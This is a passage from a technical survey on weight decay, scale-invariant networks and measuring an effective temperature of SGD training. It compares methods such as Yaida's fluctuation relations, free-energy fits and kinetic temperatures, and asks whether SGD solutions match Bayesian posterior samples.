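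If weight decay instead enters Adam as a term in the loss, Adam rescales it along with the gradient, and the angle depends on the gradient's size. When Kosson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, the fastest layer turned about 30 times faster than the slowest. With AdamW, all layers turned at similar rates, and validation accuracy was about half a percentage point higher. Forcing the layers to turn equally fast roughly eliminated this difference in accuracy.

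The predictions match experiments well, even though the random-walk assumption seems too crude for a network that is learning. In a ResNet-50 trained with momentum and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained with AdamW, the angle that the weights turned per step converged to the predicted value in every scale-invariant layer. The GPT-2 had an extra normalization of its weights to make them scale-invariant. The ResNet's output layer, which is not scale-invariant, turned more slowly because its gradient has a radial part that weakens the effective weight decay.

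To test whether rotation accounts for the benefits of weight decay, Kosson and colleagues built versions of the optimizers that keep each weight vector's length fixed and turn it by the equilibrium angle. With unchanged settings, the modified AdamW matched the original on most tasks, but on a small translation task it scored 20.0 against the original's 34.6. The weight decay setting for that task was so weak that ordinary training never came near equilibrium. Light retuning raised the modified version's score to 34.7.

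### The intrinsic learning rate

The equilibrium angle depends on the learning rate and weight decay only through their product. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, call $\eta\gamma$ the intrinsic learning rate. They derive separate differential equations for the direction and length of the weights, and find that the effective learning rate $\eta/\|w\|^2$ approaches $\sqrt{2\eta\gamma}/g$ whatever the initial length. (Their text prints the inverse of this value, but their lemma gives the value here.)

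In *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) also prove an exact symmetry behind the role of the product $\eta\gamma$. If the initial weights are multiplied by $c$, the learning rate $\eta$ by $c^2$ and the weight decay $\gamma$ by $1/c^2$, every later weight vector is $c$ times as long and the network computes the same function at every step. So for a fixed product, the ratio of $\eta$ to $\gamma$ changes only the lengths of the weight vectors, once training no longer depends on its starting point.

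For Langevin dynamics in a landscape with barriers, the general bounds on the forgetting time grow exponentially in $1/\eta$. Li and colleagues conjecture that normalized networks need only about $1/(\eta\gamma)$ steps to forget, when forgetting is measured by the distribution of their predictions instead of their weights.

They tested this on a small convolutional network for MNIST, with 500 runs for each of three schedules. One schedule kept $\eta$ and $\gamma$ constant. Another started with a learning rate four times higher and halved it twice, and the third did the same with the weight decay. From epoch 81 all three had the same intrinsic learning rate, and their average training and test errors became nearly identical. The distributions of predicted labels on individual test images also moved closer together as the estimates included more runs. In a larger network on CIFAR-10, five runs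 with different random schedules converged to similar accuracies and weight lengths after switching to common settings.

The weights themselves had not reached a stationary distribution. In a long CIFAR-10 run, the distance between the weights at two times kept increasing with the interval between them. Averaging the weights of two checkpoints from the same run improved test accuracy by 2%, which does not work for networks from different initializations. A temperature could at best describe the run's predictions. Even for predictions, independence from the starting point is necessary but not sufficient for a temperature, because a stationary distribution far from any Gibbs distribution would also be independent of the starting point.

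Li and colleagues show that the stationary distribution of their differential equation depends on the batch size $B$ through $\eta\gamma/B$ when each example's loss is independent of the other examples in the minibatch, as with layer normalization. This agrees with the temperature formula above. A larger batch leaves the angle per step unchanged but makes a larger share of each turn systematic. Under batch normalization, the dependence on $\eta\gamma/B$ is only approximate, because the minibatch's mean and standard deviation add further noise.

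### Collapse of the length and periodic restarts

At an interpolating minimum, $g$ goes to zero, so the equilibrium length does too. Once the gradient is negligible, only weight decay changes the weights. In the running example, the squared length then shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 10,000 steps, and the effective learning rate grows by the same factor.

This growth ends when the effective learning rate exceeds $2/\tilde h$, where $\tilde h$ is the curvature of the loss on the unit sphere, because SGD then becomes unstable. Starting from 0.01 with $\tilde h = 1$, the effective learning rate takes about 53,000 steps, or 136 epochs, to reach that limit, and the squared length is then 0.05. The parameters jump out of the minimum, the loss rises and the gradients grow again. If $g$ goes back to 1, a single step raises the squared length to 0.25 and cuts the effective learning rate from 2 to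 0.4. Training becomes stable again within a few steps, and the loss starts to fall again.

Li and colleagues found this behaviour in a ResNet trained with full gradients on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network easily classified all the images correctly but could not stay at low loss until they turned off the weight decay. They also give a two-parameter example, $L = x^2/(x^2+y^2)$. Gradient flow always lowers this loss, with or without weight decay, while gradient descent with weight decay is chaotic near the origin.

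Lobacheva and colleagues studied the cycle by training small convolutional networks and ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs at constant learning rates, with a batch size of 128. In most of these experiments, extra normalization layers and a frozen output layer made every trainable weight scale-invariant. In each period, the weights grew while the loss was high, shrank once the network fitted nearly all its training images, and grew abruptly when training became unstable.

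For the convolutional network with weight decay of 0.001, periods appeared at learning rates from 0.003 to 0.3. Their length scaled roughly as $1/(\eta\gamma)$, so they were shorter at higher learning rates. At a learning rate of 1, training got stuck at high loss, and at a learning rate of 0.001, the weights did not shrink far enough within 1,000 epochs.

To confirm the cause, they fixed the length of the weights partway through a run that would otherwise have become unstable at epoch 200. Fixing it at epoch 150 prevented the instability, while fixing it at epoch 180 allowed one rise in the loss before training converged permanently. The cycle also appeared with full-batch gradient descent, so it does not depend on gradient noise.

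These results are consistent with the equilibrium theory but limit where it applies. Lobacheva and colleagues prove that if $g$ stays between two bounds, the squared length eventually stays between the two corresponding equilibrium values. When $g$ varies little, these values nearly coincide and the squared length settles near the equilibrium of Wan and colleagues, but when $g$ swings between nearly zero and large values, the range between them is wide enough to contain whole periods.

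Networks from successive periods differed much more than those within one period, and on CIFAR-10 an ensemble of them soon had about the same test error as an ensemble of independently trained networks. This diversity comes from escapes that occur when the steps become too long, rather than from thermal exploration of many minima. A temperature computed from the spread of the weights over several periods would therefore be high even though thermal noise did not cause the spread.

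Most practitioners never see a restart because data augmentation makes the training set harder to fit, which delays or prevents the shrinking phase, and because ordinary runs are short and use decreasing learning rates. Lobacheva and colleagues still found periodic behavior when they trained a sufficiently wide network with augmentation, momentum and all its weights trainable for enough epochs at a constant learning rate.

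### The ideal-gas description

If the gradients do not vanish, one can ask whether the stationary state has a real temperature. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, propose an analogy with an ideal gas. Their basic model assumes isotropic noise: at unit length, the minibatch gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d-1$ directions perpendicular to the weights. The direction of the weights then has a Gibbs distribution proportional to $e^{-L/T}$, with

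$$T = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\gamma\sigma^2}{2(d-1)}} .$$

This is the earlier temperature formula with $g^2 = (d-1)\sigma^2$, apart from the difference between $d$ and $d-1$. The weight decay $\gamma$ corresponds to the pressure $p$, and half the squared length of the weights to the volume $V$. The equilibrium length then satisfies the ideal gas law

$$pV = \frac{d-1}{2}\,T .$$

The left side of the law is the weight-decay penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w\|^2$, and the right side is $T/2$ per direction, as at a quadratic minimum.

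The analogy also predicts how the entropy $S$, a measure of how widely the weights spread, responds to the two settings:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\eta} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\gamma} = \frac{d-1}{2} .$$

Physicists call this kind of identity a Maxwell relation. Sadrtdinov and colleagues first checked the model in a three-dimensional simulation with isotropic noise, where the loss and entropy matched the exact formulas. They then trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 parameters on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each of many combinations of $\eta$ and $\gamma$. They estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 saved weight vectors and smoothed the results with a quadratic fit.

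The length of the weights followed the theory closely, except at large $\eta$ and $\gamma$, where the mean gradient adds to the length. The two sides of the Maxwell relation differed by at most 3.0%. The corresponding maximum was 5.6% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. For a small convolutional network, it was 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and 23.3% on CIFAR-100, with average errors of 6.1% and 12.3%. The largest errors occurred near the edges of the tested ranges.

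The Maxwell relation follows from the symmetry that Lobacheva and colleagues proved. Multiplying $\eta$ by $c^2$ and dividing $\gamma$ by $c^2$ stretches the stationary distribution by a factor $c$, which raises its entropy by $(d-1)\log c$. Dividing this by $2\log c$, the size of the change in both $\log\eta$ and $\log\gamma$, gives the relation above. Sadrtdinov and colleagues consider the relation stronger evidence for the analogy than the length, because it does not follow directly from their differential equation. But any stationary distribution of a scale-invariant network must satisfy it, with or without a temperature, so the experiment mainly tests the entropy estimates.

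The Gibbs form has not been tested in the networks. Their noise is not isotropic, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues replace the loss in the exponent with an unknown modified loss, as Chaudhari and Soatto did for ordinary networks. The gradient variance also changed with $\eta\gamma$. At a weight decay of 0.1, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to about 0.3 lowered the computed temperature.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose a narrow network partly because a wide one can fit all its training data. When they trained a ResNet-18 eight times as wide at a fixed effective learning rate, the loss and the gradient noise levelled off only at the three highest rates. At lower rates, both were still falling long after the first 10,000 steps, which they interpret as the limit of zero temperature. The weights shrink in these runs too, but they don't rotate faster as they shrink because the effective learning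 rate is fixed, so the feedback that causes periodic restarts is missing.

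## Measuring the temperature of a run

In their ideal-gas description of normalized networks, Sadrtdinov and colleagues compute a temperature from the gradient variance, using a formula that assumes isotropic noise. One can instead measure a temperature from how the parameters, gradients and loss behave during the run. Most methods for this require a stationary distribution, so the first step is to check whether one exists.

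### Yaida's stationarity tests

In a stationary state, the average of any quantity is the same before and after a training step. Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, applies this to the squared length of the parameter vector. One step of SGD changes it by $-2\eta\,\theta\cdot\hat g + \eta^2\|\hat g\|^2$. Setting the average change to zero gives

$$\langle\theta\cdot\nabla L\rangle = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\langle\|\hat g\|^2\big\rangle ,$$

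where the angle brackets are averages over the stationary distribution. The left side measures how strongly the loss pulls the parameters back, and the right side how strongly the steps push them outward. With momentum $\mu$, the right side becomes $\frac{\eta(1+\mu)}{2}\langle\|v\|^2\rangle$, where $v$ is the step divided by $\eta$. The derivation uses the discrete update directly, so it needs no differential equation, Gaussian noise or quadratic loss.

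Recording both sides takes little extra computation, because the minibatch gradient is already available. Yaida averages each side over the second half of the run so far and checks whether the two averages agree. He trained a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, then continued at lower rates. The averages converged to each other every time, but more slowly at lower learning rates.

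The same relation gives a temperature. Under a Gibbs distribution, integration by parts shows that $\langle\theta_i\,\partial_i L\rangle = T$ for every parameter, so with $d$ parameters

$$T = \frac{1}{d}\,\langle\theta\cdot\nabla L\rangle = \frac{\eta}{2d}\,\big\langle\|\hat g\|^2\big\rangle .$$

For weak mean gradients and isotropic noise, this is the familiar $\eta\sigma^2/(2B)$. It also includes the correction for finite steps.

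Yaida's relation also holds for each direction separately. Computing it per direction shows whether the temperature is the same in every direction, as a Gibbs distribution requires. The sum over directions can't show this, because it balances in any stationary state.

Yaida cautions that agreement is necessary for stationarity but not sufficient. The sum mostly reflects the directions with the strongest noise, so the weights could still be drifting in flat directions. At small learning rates there may also be a separate stationary distribution around each minimum, and agreement then doesn't show the balance between minima. Yaida used a weight decay of 0.01 because cross-entropy without it may have no stationary distribution.

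Both sides go to zero at an interpolating minimum, so their ratio is a better comparison than their difference. In the one-parameter regression without label noise, with curvature 1 and $w$ measured from the minimum, the left side stays about 20 times larger than the right throughout the collapse.

A second relation comes from applying the same argument to the loss:

$$\big\langle\|\nabla L\|^2\big\rangle = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\langle \hat g^{\top}H\hat g\big\rangle + \text{higher orders in } \eta .$$

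Measuring the left side at several learning rates shows where the approximation of a quadratic loss with constant noise holds. The measurement takes one full gradient per epoch. If the approximation is good, the measured values lie on a straight line through the origin when plotted against the learning rate. For the MNIST network they stayed on the line up to a learning rate of about 0.01, but for the CIFAR-10 network they already curved at about 0.001. The learning rate in the running example is a hundred times higher than that, so a temperature formula that assumes constant noise may be quite inaccurate.

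### Response to a small force

Another way to measure a temperature, common in physics, is to compare how much a system fluctuates with how far it moves under a small force. For SGD, one can add a force $f$ along a direction $u$ by training on $L - f\,u\cdot\theta$. Near a quadratic minimum with curvature $h$ along $u$, this shifts the average position by $f/h$. The variance without the force is $\eta c/(2Bh)$, where $c$ is the single-example gradient variance along $u$. Dividing the variance by the shift per unit force gives

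$$T = \frac{\eta c}{2B},$$

which is the loss temperature in that direction. One does not need to know the curvature, because it cancels.

Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use a time-dependent version of this method. Let $\bar C$ be the correlation between the weights at two times, and $\bar\chi$ the response at the later time to a weak force that starts at the earlier one. Both are averages over all weights, scaled so that $\bar C$ starts at 1. In thermal equilibrium,

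$$\bar\chi = \frac{1}{T}\,(1 - \bar C),$$

so a plot of response against correlation is a straight line with slope $-1/T$.

Their model is a single-layer network that separates two Gaussian clouds of points. It uses a squared hinge loss, which is zero for any example on the correct side of the boundary by at least a fixed margin. They take the limit of infinitely many weights and examples in a fixed ratio, where dynamical mean-field theory gives equations for the correlation and the response. They solve these numerically, so they don't need to apply a force to an actual network.

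When there are too many examples to fit, the training error stays positive and SGD reaches a stationary state. In that state, the plot was a straight line, so a single temperature, 0.015 in one example, described all time separations. The temperature rose with the learning rate, but it was highest at an intermediate batch size, which Mignacco and Urbani found surprising.

Much of this peak probably occurs because their minibatch step adds up the gradients instead of averaging them. If each example has probability $b$ of being in the minibatch, the variance of the sum is proportional to $b(1-b)$, which is small for both very small and very large batches. With averaged gradients, the smallest batches should have the highest temperature.

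A bent line means the temperature depends on the time scale. Mignacco and Urbani found this in a variant of SGD that keeps each example in the minibatch for a while. The temperature was constant only over times longer than the minibatch's correlation time. Shuffling the data each epoch also creates correlations between minibatches, so the line may bend in ordinary training runs too.

If the network can fit every example with the required margin, all the gradients vanish and the weights stop moving. The measured temperature then goes to zero at any learning rate and batch size. This is the right value for the final state, but it is the same whether the path there was very noisy or quiet. In this case, Mignacco and Urbani therefore start two copies of the network from the same weights, train them on different random minibatches, and measure the distance between them at the end.

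This distance depends on the noise that accumulated before the weights stopped. Like the temperature, it increased the longer examples stayed in the minibatch and peaked at an intermediate batch size. Both measures are available when the training error is positive, and there they behaved consistently. Runs with more noise ended with fewer examples exactly on the margin, which Mignacco and Urbani interpret as a sign of a wider region of solutions.

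The distance is useful for comparing the noise of different settings, but we can't convert it into a value of $\beta$, because it also depends on the starting point and on how long the noise lasted. An unstable stretch of training can also amplify a small initial difference.

### Scaling tests at fixed η/B

The easiest test does not involve gradients at all. Multiply the learning rate and the batch size by the same factor, and check whether the training curves still coincide when plotted against epochs. In the running example, one could compare a batch size of 128 with a batch size of 64 at a learning rate of 0.05 and a batch size of 256 at a learning rate of 0.2. (For Adam, $\eta/\sqrt B$ is the ratio to keep fixed.)

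*On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* (Sclocchi and Wyart, 2023) cites *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski et al., 2017) for the idea that $\eta/B$ controls the noise. The 2017 paper assumed noise proportional to the Hessian, but the test does not depend on this assumption. If time is measured as the sum of the learning rates, $\eta$ and $B$ appear in the differential equation for SGD only as the ratio $\eta/B$, whatever the gradient covariance. Matching curves from runs with the same ratio are therefore evidence for the differential equation, but not for a Gibbs distribution.

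Sclocchi and Wyart work out where the scaling fails for a linear classifier whose labels depend on one direction of the input. They train it with a hinge loss until every example exceeds a margin $\kappa$. Gradient noise builds up weights in the uninformative directions, to a length proportional to $\eta/B$. To classify an example at a small distance $x$ from the boundary correctly, the informative weight must be larger than these by a factor of about $1/x$. If the density of examples near the boundary falls as $x^{\chi}$, the closest of $n$ examples lies at a distance of about $n^{-\gamma}$, with

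$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1+\chi} .$$

The informative weight must therefore grow to about $(\eta/B)\,n^{\gamma}$ before training can stop. This argument fails in two cases, which gives three regimes:

| Regime | Condition | What determines the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-dominated SGD | small batches and large $\eta/B$ | $\eta/B$ |
| Gradient descent | $\eta/B$ below a threshold proportional to $\kappa$ | the margin |
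| First-step-dominated SGD | large batches and high learning rates | $\eta$ |

In the last regime, the first step alone moves the informative weight by an amount proportional to $\eta$. This exceeds $(\eta/B)\,n^{\gamma}$ when the batch size is larger than the critical value

$$B^{*} \sim n^{\gamma} .$$

Training can then finish before the noise has a noticeable effect. Harder problems have more examples near the decision boundary, so they have a smaller $\chi$ and a critical batch size that grows faster with the amount of data.

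Sclocchi and Wyart looked for these regimes in a network with five hidden layers that separated even from odd MNIST digits, and in a convolutional network that separated animals from other objects in CIFAR-10. They measured how strongly the outputs aligned with the correct labels on test images. With a small margin, both networks showed all three regimes. For MNIST, the critical batch size grew as $n^{0.2}$, so ten times more data raises it by a factor of 1.6. This exponent implies $\chi \approx 4$, while an independent study of kernel regression gave 6. For CIFAR-10, both methods gave a $\chi$ of 1.5.

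The three regimes were less clear with a large margin. The MNIST network still showed signs of them, with a critical batch size that grew as $n^{0.4}$, but at large batch sizes its output no longer reached its final size in the first few steps. Early stopping removed most of the dependence of the CIFAR-10 network's performance on $\eta$ and $B$.

All these runs end at zero training loss, where the measured temperature would be zero. The ratio $\eta/B$ still determines where the noise-dominated runs stop. Sclocchi and Wyart point out that this ratio is not a thermodynamic temperature, because the dynamics generally do not reach equilibrium.

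Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent in multilayer neural networks*, instead map training by $\eta/B$ and the variance of the initial weights. They found three phases in a network with two hidden layers, tanh activations and squared error. In the first, the network learns well. In the second, large initial weights push the activations into the flat parts of the tanh function, where the gradients nearly vanish, and the network does not learn. In the third, strong fluctuations prevent learning.

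Two runs with the same $\eta/B$ can therefore behave quite differently because of their initial weights. The diagram uses $\eta/B$ as the temperature, so it shows how this ratio affects a run but doesn't test whether the run has a temperature in any other sense. It also can't show the first-step-dominated regime, where $\eta$ matters separately from $B$.

### Free-energy fits

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, infer a temperature from the loss and the spread of the weights. They take the mean training loss as the energy $U$ and the entropy of the weight distribution as $S$, and define the free energy

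$$F = U - TS .$$

Of all distributions, the Gibbs distribution at temperature $T$ has the lowest free energy. If SGD minimizes $F$ at a temperature that depends on the learning rate, then the temperature must be

$$T = \frac{dU}{dS},$$

the change in loss divided by the change in entropy between two runs with slightly different learning rates.

The experiments used scale-invariant convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 at many fixed learning rates with a batch size of 128 and 1.6 million steps per run. Keeping the weights on a sphere of fixed radius held the effective learning rate constant during each run. A narrow network with 8 channels could not fit all the training data. Its loss and entropy levelled off except at the lowest learning rates, and the fitted temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate. Sadrtdinov and colleagues note in the ideal-gas paper that this rise was not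 linear.

A good fit is weaker evidence for a Gibbs distribution than it seems. Near a quadratic minimum with constant noise, the covariance of the weights is proportional to $\eta$. The energy then rises above its minimum by $\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(C)/(4B)$, and the entropy is $\frac{d}{2}\log\eta$ plus a constant, so

$$\frac{dU}{dS} = \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(C)}{2Bd} .$$

This is the average temperature over all directions, and it doesn't depend on the shape of $C$. The experiment also compares the free energy only with that of runs at other learning rates, and the fitted temperature minimizes it by construction. The experiment therefore tests only whether $T$ is well defined and rises with the learning rate.

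In this quadratic calculation, the temperature is proportional to $\eta$. The nonlinear fits suggest that the noise or the curvature changes with the learning rate, although errors in the entropy estimate could also make the fits nonlinear. Sadrtdinov and colleagues estimate the entropy from distances between nearest neighbours among 1,000 points on the training path. The number of points needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the number of weights, so they assume only that their estimate correlates with the true entropy. They keep the batch size fixed, so their results do not test the dependence on $\eta/B$.

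A wider network with 64 channels could fit the training data. At moderate learning rates it behaved much like the narrow one. At low learning rates its loss and entropy kept falling, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues calculated $dU/dS$ from successive times in the same run instead of from different learning rates, and found that it decayed towards zero. They interpret this as a sharp transition to zero temperature, because noise no longer prevents convergence to a minimum. But full-batch gradient descent can also lower both the loss and the spread of recent weights, so a positive value during the decay is not enough to show that noise is present.

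Plotting gradient sizes is a more direct way to check whether the noise will vanish. Near an interpolating minimum, single-example gradients should shrink in proportion to the mean gradient. In the wide network trained on 50,000 examples, they shrank only as the mean gradient's 0.78th power. With fewer examples, the exponent approached 1. Sadrtdinov and colleagues could not determine whether the single-example gradients in the full-data run would level off or start to shrink faster, because finding out would have required an impractically long run.

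### Kinetic temperature of layers and filters

In *On the Thermodynamic Interpretation of Deep Learning Systems* (2021), Fioresi, Faglioni and colleagues treat each weight as a gas particle of mass 1. The particle's velocity is the weight's change from one step to the next, and the temperature of a layer is the mean kinetic energy of its weights. They found significantly different temperatures in different parts of the network, and no elementary function of the learning rate and batch size described them.

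Part of the departure from $\eta/B$ follows from this definition. One step of plain SGD changes a weight by $-\eta\hat g_i$, so its kinetic temperature is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\big\langle\hat g_i^2\big\rangle .$$

The kinetic temperature of a weight is proportional to $\eta^2/B$ if noise of constant variance dominates the gradient. Dividing it by $\eta$ gives the right side of Yaida's relation for that weight, so a kinetic temperature is comparable with a loss temperature only after this division.

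In *Geometric Deep Learning*, Lapenna, Faglioni and colleagues (2023) measured temperatures that come close to this scaling. They trained two kinds of graph neural network on MNIST images converted into graphs, and measured the temperature over another 100 epochs after accuracy had levelled off. The temperature of most layers was proportional to $1/B$ and rose roughly as the square of the learning rate, or slightly faster. In the earlier convolutional network of Fioresi and colleagues, only the output layer's temperature was linear in $1/B$. The remaining differences may arise because the gradient variance depends on where the weights settle.

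The optimizer complicates this explanation. Lapenna and colleagues mention both SGD and Adam when they describe their training. When noise dominates, the size of a single Adam step hardly depends on $B$. But an epoch contains $n/B$ steps, so independent Adam steps would also produce a squared displacement proportional to $\eta^2/B$ over an epoch. A kinetic temperature is hard to interpret without knowing the optimizer and the interval over which the velocity was measured.

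Temperatures can also differ within a layer. Lapenna and colleagues found large differences between rows of the same weight matrix. *Thermodynamics modeling of deep learning systems for a temperature based filter pruning* (2023) measured the velocities of 12 convolutional filters between epochs in a network trained on MNIST with Adam. Removing the two hottest filters lowered test accuracy from 98.9% to 96.9%, while removing the two coldest lowered it to 75.7%. The hot filters may have moved so much because the loss barely depended on them. Under plain SGD, such filters would have small gradients and would probably be cold, so pruning the hottest filters may not carry over to other optimizers.

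### Why one run can have several temperatures

A network with two parameters is enough to make these measurements disagree. Take the settings of the running example, and let the curvatures be 1 and 0.01, with noise proportional to the Hessian and independent minibatches. Ignoring the small correction for finite steps, the methods give the following posterior temperatures (the loss temperature times $n$):

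| Measurement | Posterior temperature |
|---|---|
| Yaida's relation, steep direction | 19.5 |
| Yaida's relation, flat direction | 0.195 |
| Yaida's relation, average of both | 9.9 |
| Free-energy fit | 9.9 |
| Kinetic energy divided by $\eta$, average of both | 9.9 |
| Response to a force, initial slope | 9.9 |
| Response to a force, after a very long time | 0.39 |
| Response to a force, final slope | 0.195 |

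The measurements that give 9.9 agree because they all average the noise strength over the two directions equally. A constant force eventually moves the flat parameter 100 times as far as the steep one, so the long-time response mostly reflects the flat direction. The plot of response against correlation is bent, so the problem would be visible even in averages over both parameters. Every entry in the table would be the same under a Gibbs distribution.

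For real networks, *Partial local entropy and anisotropy in deep weight spaces* (2020) defines a temperature for each layer from the variance of the layer's average gradient. The paper describes this as a crude approximation because the noise also differs between directions within a layer. Late in training, the signal and noise of all layers decayed in the same way, so the layer temperatures fell while the ratios between them stayed fixed. Feng and Tu also found that their effective temperature fell during training.

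Keeping $\eta/B$ fixed and staying below the critical batch size should reproduce the solution of a noise-dominated run at another batch size, even if the final fluctuations are zero. However, this ratio does not give a $\beta$ for a tempered posterior over the final weights.

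## Comparing SGD solutions with posterior samples

A temperature measured from the fluctuations of one run gives no information about how often independent runs reach each solution. If SGD samples from a tempered posterior, those frequencies should also match the posterior probabilities. A direct test is to train many networks from independent initial weights, sample from the posterior for the same data and architecture, and compare the two collections.

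### Designing the comparison

Comparing weights directly is the strictest test, but it is rarely practical. Samples in a million dimensions almost never lie close together, and swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing what the network computes. Researchers can instead compare predictions on a fixed set of inputs, or sort the solutions into clusters and compare the fraction of SGD solutions in each cluster with the fraction of posterior samples.

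SGD solutions and posterior samples can have similar distributions over functions even when their distributions over weights differ. In the model $f = abx$ with label noise, SGD ends on the curve $a^2 = b^2$, which has probability zero under every tempered posterior. But the function depends only on the product $ab$, and SGD's distribution of $ab$ could still be close to the posterior's.

The posterior is hard to sample. In principle, one could draw random initial weights until a network happens to fit the data. But Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate that random initial weights have about a 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of giving nearly the same predictions as the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as Langevin sampling or a formula for infinitely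 wide networks. Langevin sampling has the right distribution in the long run, but Scherlis and Belrose consider the time it needs unrealistic for deep networks. If the sampler starts from SGD's own solutions and hardly moves, its samples will resemble those solutions even if SGD doesn't sample from the posterior.

The temperature should be calculated from the learning rate, batch size and gradient covariance before looking at the samples. If it is fitted to the samples instead, their agreement with the posterior is weaker evidence. With two clusters, for example, adjusting one exponent can turn a 60:40 split into any other split that favours the same cluster.

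The zero-temperature limit of the posterior may not describe the solution that an interpolating SGD run reaches. That limit comes from training for infinite time and then removing the noise, and *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that removing the noise first need not give the same result. That paper and *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) base their Bayesian theories on Langevin training, and the latter notes that the minibatch noise of ordinary SGD has more structure than Langevin noise.

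A useful control is to train with full gradients from the same initial weights. If these noiseless runs match the posterior as well as SGD does, gradient noise cannot be the reason for the match.

Scherlis and Belrose think it "likely false" that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. They find it more plausible that the share of runs ending in each low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the neighbourhood around it. This hypothesis is weaker because the weights could have any distribution within a region. They found that overfitted networks have smaller neighbourhoods, as the weaker hypothesis would suggest, but measuring a neighbourhood's volume does not show how often training ends in it. The weaker hypothesis also contains no $\beta$, so confirming it would not determine a temperature for SGD.

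### A million trained networks

The best-known comparison of functions is by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd MNIST digits, using 10,000 images, squared error, a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 32. Each run stopped after the first epoch in which the network classified every training image correctly. They then recorded the network's labels on 100 test images and counted two networks as the same function if all 100 labels agreed, so there were $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$ possible functions.

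The experiment compared a million trained networks with a million samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a Bayesian neural network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. The test set has to be small, because doubling it roughly squares the number of samples needed.

The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. In both cases, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability, and the two probabilities for each of these functions typically agreed to within a factor of 10. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with convolutional and recurrent networks, with other datasets, and with Adam and three other adaptive optimizers.

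This is impressive evidence that the architecture and the initial distribution of the weights largely determine what a network learns. The formula $n\eta/(2B)$ gives a temperature of 1.6 for these settings, close to the ordinary posterior's temperature of 1, but the experiment cannot confirm that value. Mingard and colleagues define the posterior with a likelihood of 1 for functions that fit every training label and 0 for all others. Raising 1 or 0 to any positive power $\beta$ changes nothing, so this posterior is the same at every temperature. Their calculations with squared error use a Gaussian likelihood, where temperature can enter through the assumed noise variance, but the runs stop at the first epoch in which the network fits every training label, probably long before they reach a stationary distribution.

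Much of the randomness in the experiment comes from the initial weights. Mingard and colleagues compared the results with the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network at an infinitesimal learning rate and so has no minibatch noise. The functions this produced accounted for 77.5% of the posterior's probability and 65.8% of SGD's. The other functions may be missing because the learning rate is infinitesimal rather than because there is no gradient noise, so full-batch gradient descent at SGD's learning rate would be a better control.

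Mingard and colleagues warn that analogies with statistical mechanics may hold only on prohibitively long time scales. They prefer an explanation based on basins of attraction, in which SGD is more likely to first reach functions that occupy more of parameter space. They compare this with evolution, which tends to find common structures before rare ones without ever reaching a steady state.

This explanation holds only if functions differ greatly in volume. With 20% of the training labels randomized and 50 test images, the functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the probability under the posterior, but only 24.3% of the probability under training. The average test error was 13.4% after training and 5.8% under the posterior.

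The batch size had smaller effects. With Adam and cross-entropy, the test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Raising the learning rate fourfold at the largest batch size lowered the error to 2.14%. With squared error, larger batches generalized better. No single rule that noisier runs are closer to the posterior, or further from it, would explain both trends.

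### SGD as diffusion in a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, make a claim about the weights. They propose that late in training SGD moves like a particle in a porous rock. The pores are regions of low loss, and narrow passages and dead ends slow the particle down. Three quantities describe the motion:

- The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ acts as the fractal dimension of the pores, since it determines how the volume of low-loss parameters scales.
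- The spectral dimension $d_s$ measures how fast the particle reaches new places. The volume it has visited grows as $t^{d_s/2}$.
- The walk dimension $d_{\text{walk}}$ describes the distance from the starting point, which grows as $t^{1/d_{\text{walk}}}$. Brownian motion has $d_{\text{walk}} = 2$, and a larger value means slower spreading.

A relation from the physics of porous media, named after Alexander and Orbach, connects them:

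$$d_{\text{walk}} = \frac{2\lambda}{d_s} .$$

Next comes the strength of the diffusion. Crossing a distance $\xi$ takes a time proportional to $\xi^{d_{\text{walk}}}$, and a diffusion coefficient is a squared distance divided by a time, so

$$D_\xi = \xi^{\,2 - 2\lambda/d_s} .$$

The length $\xi$ sets the scale over which the theory averages out small irregularities in the loss.

To describe the slow spreading, Hennick and De Baerdemacker replace the time derivative in the equation for the probability density with a fractional derivative, which gives past states a slowly fading influence. In a steady state this derivative is zero, so the memory affects how long the system takes to settle but not where it settles. If $D_\xi$ is a constant number, the two flows of probability cancel as in Langevin dynamics, and the steady state is

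$$p_s(\theta) \propto e^{-\gamma L(\theta)/D_\xi},$$

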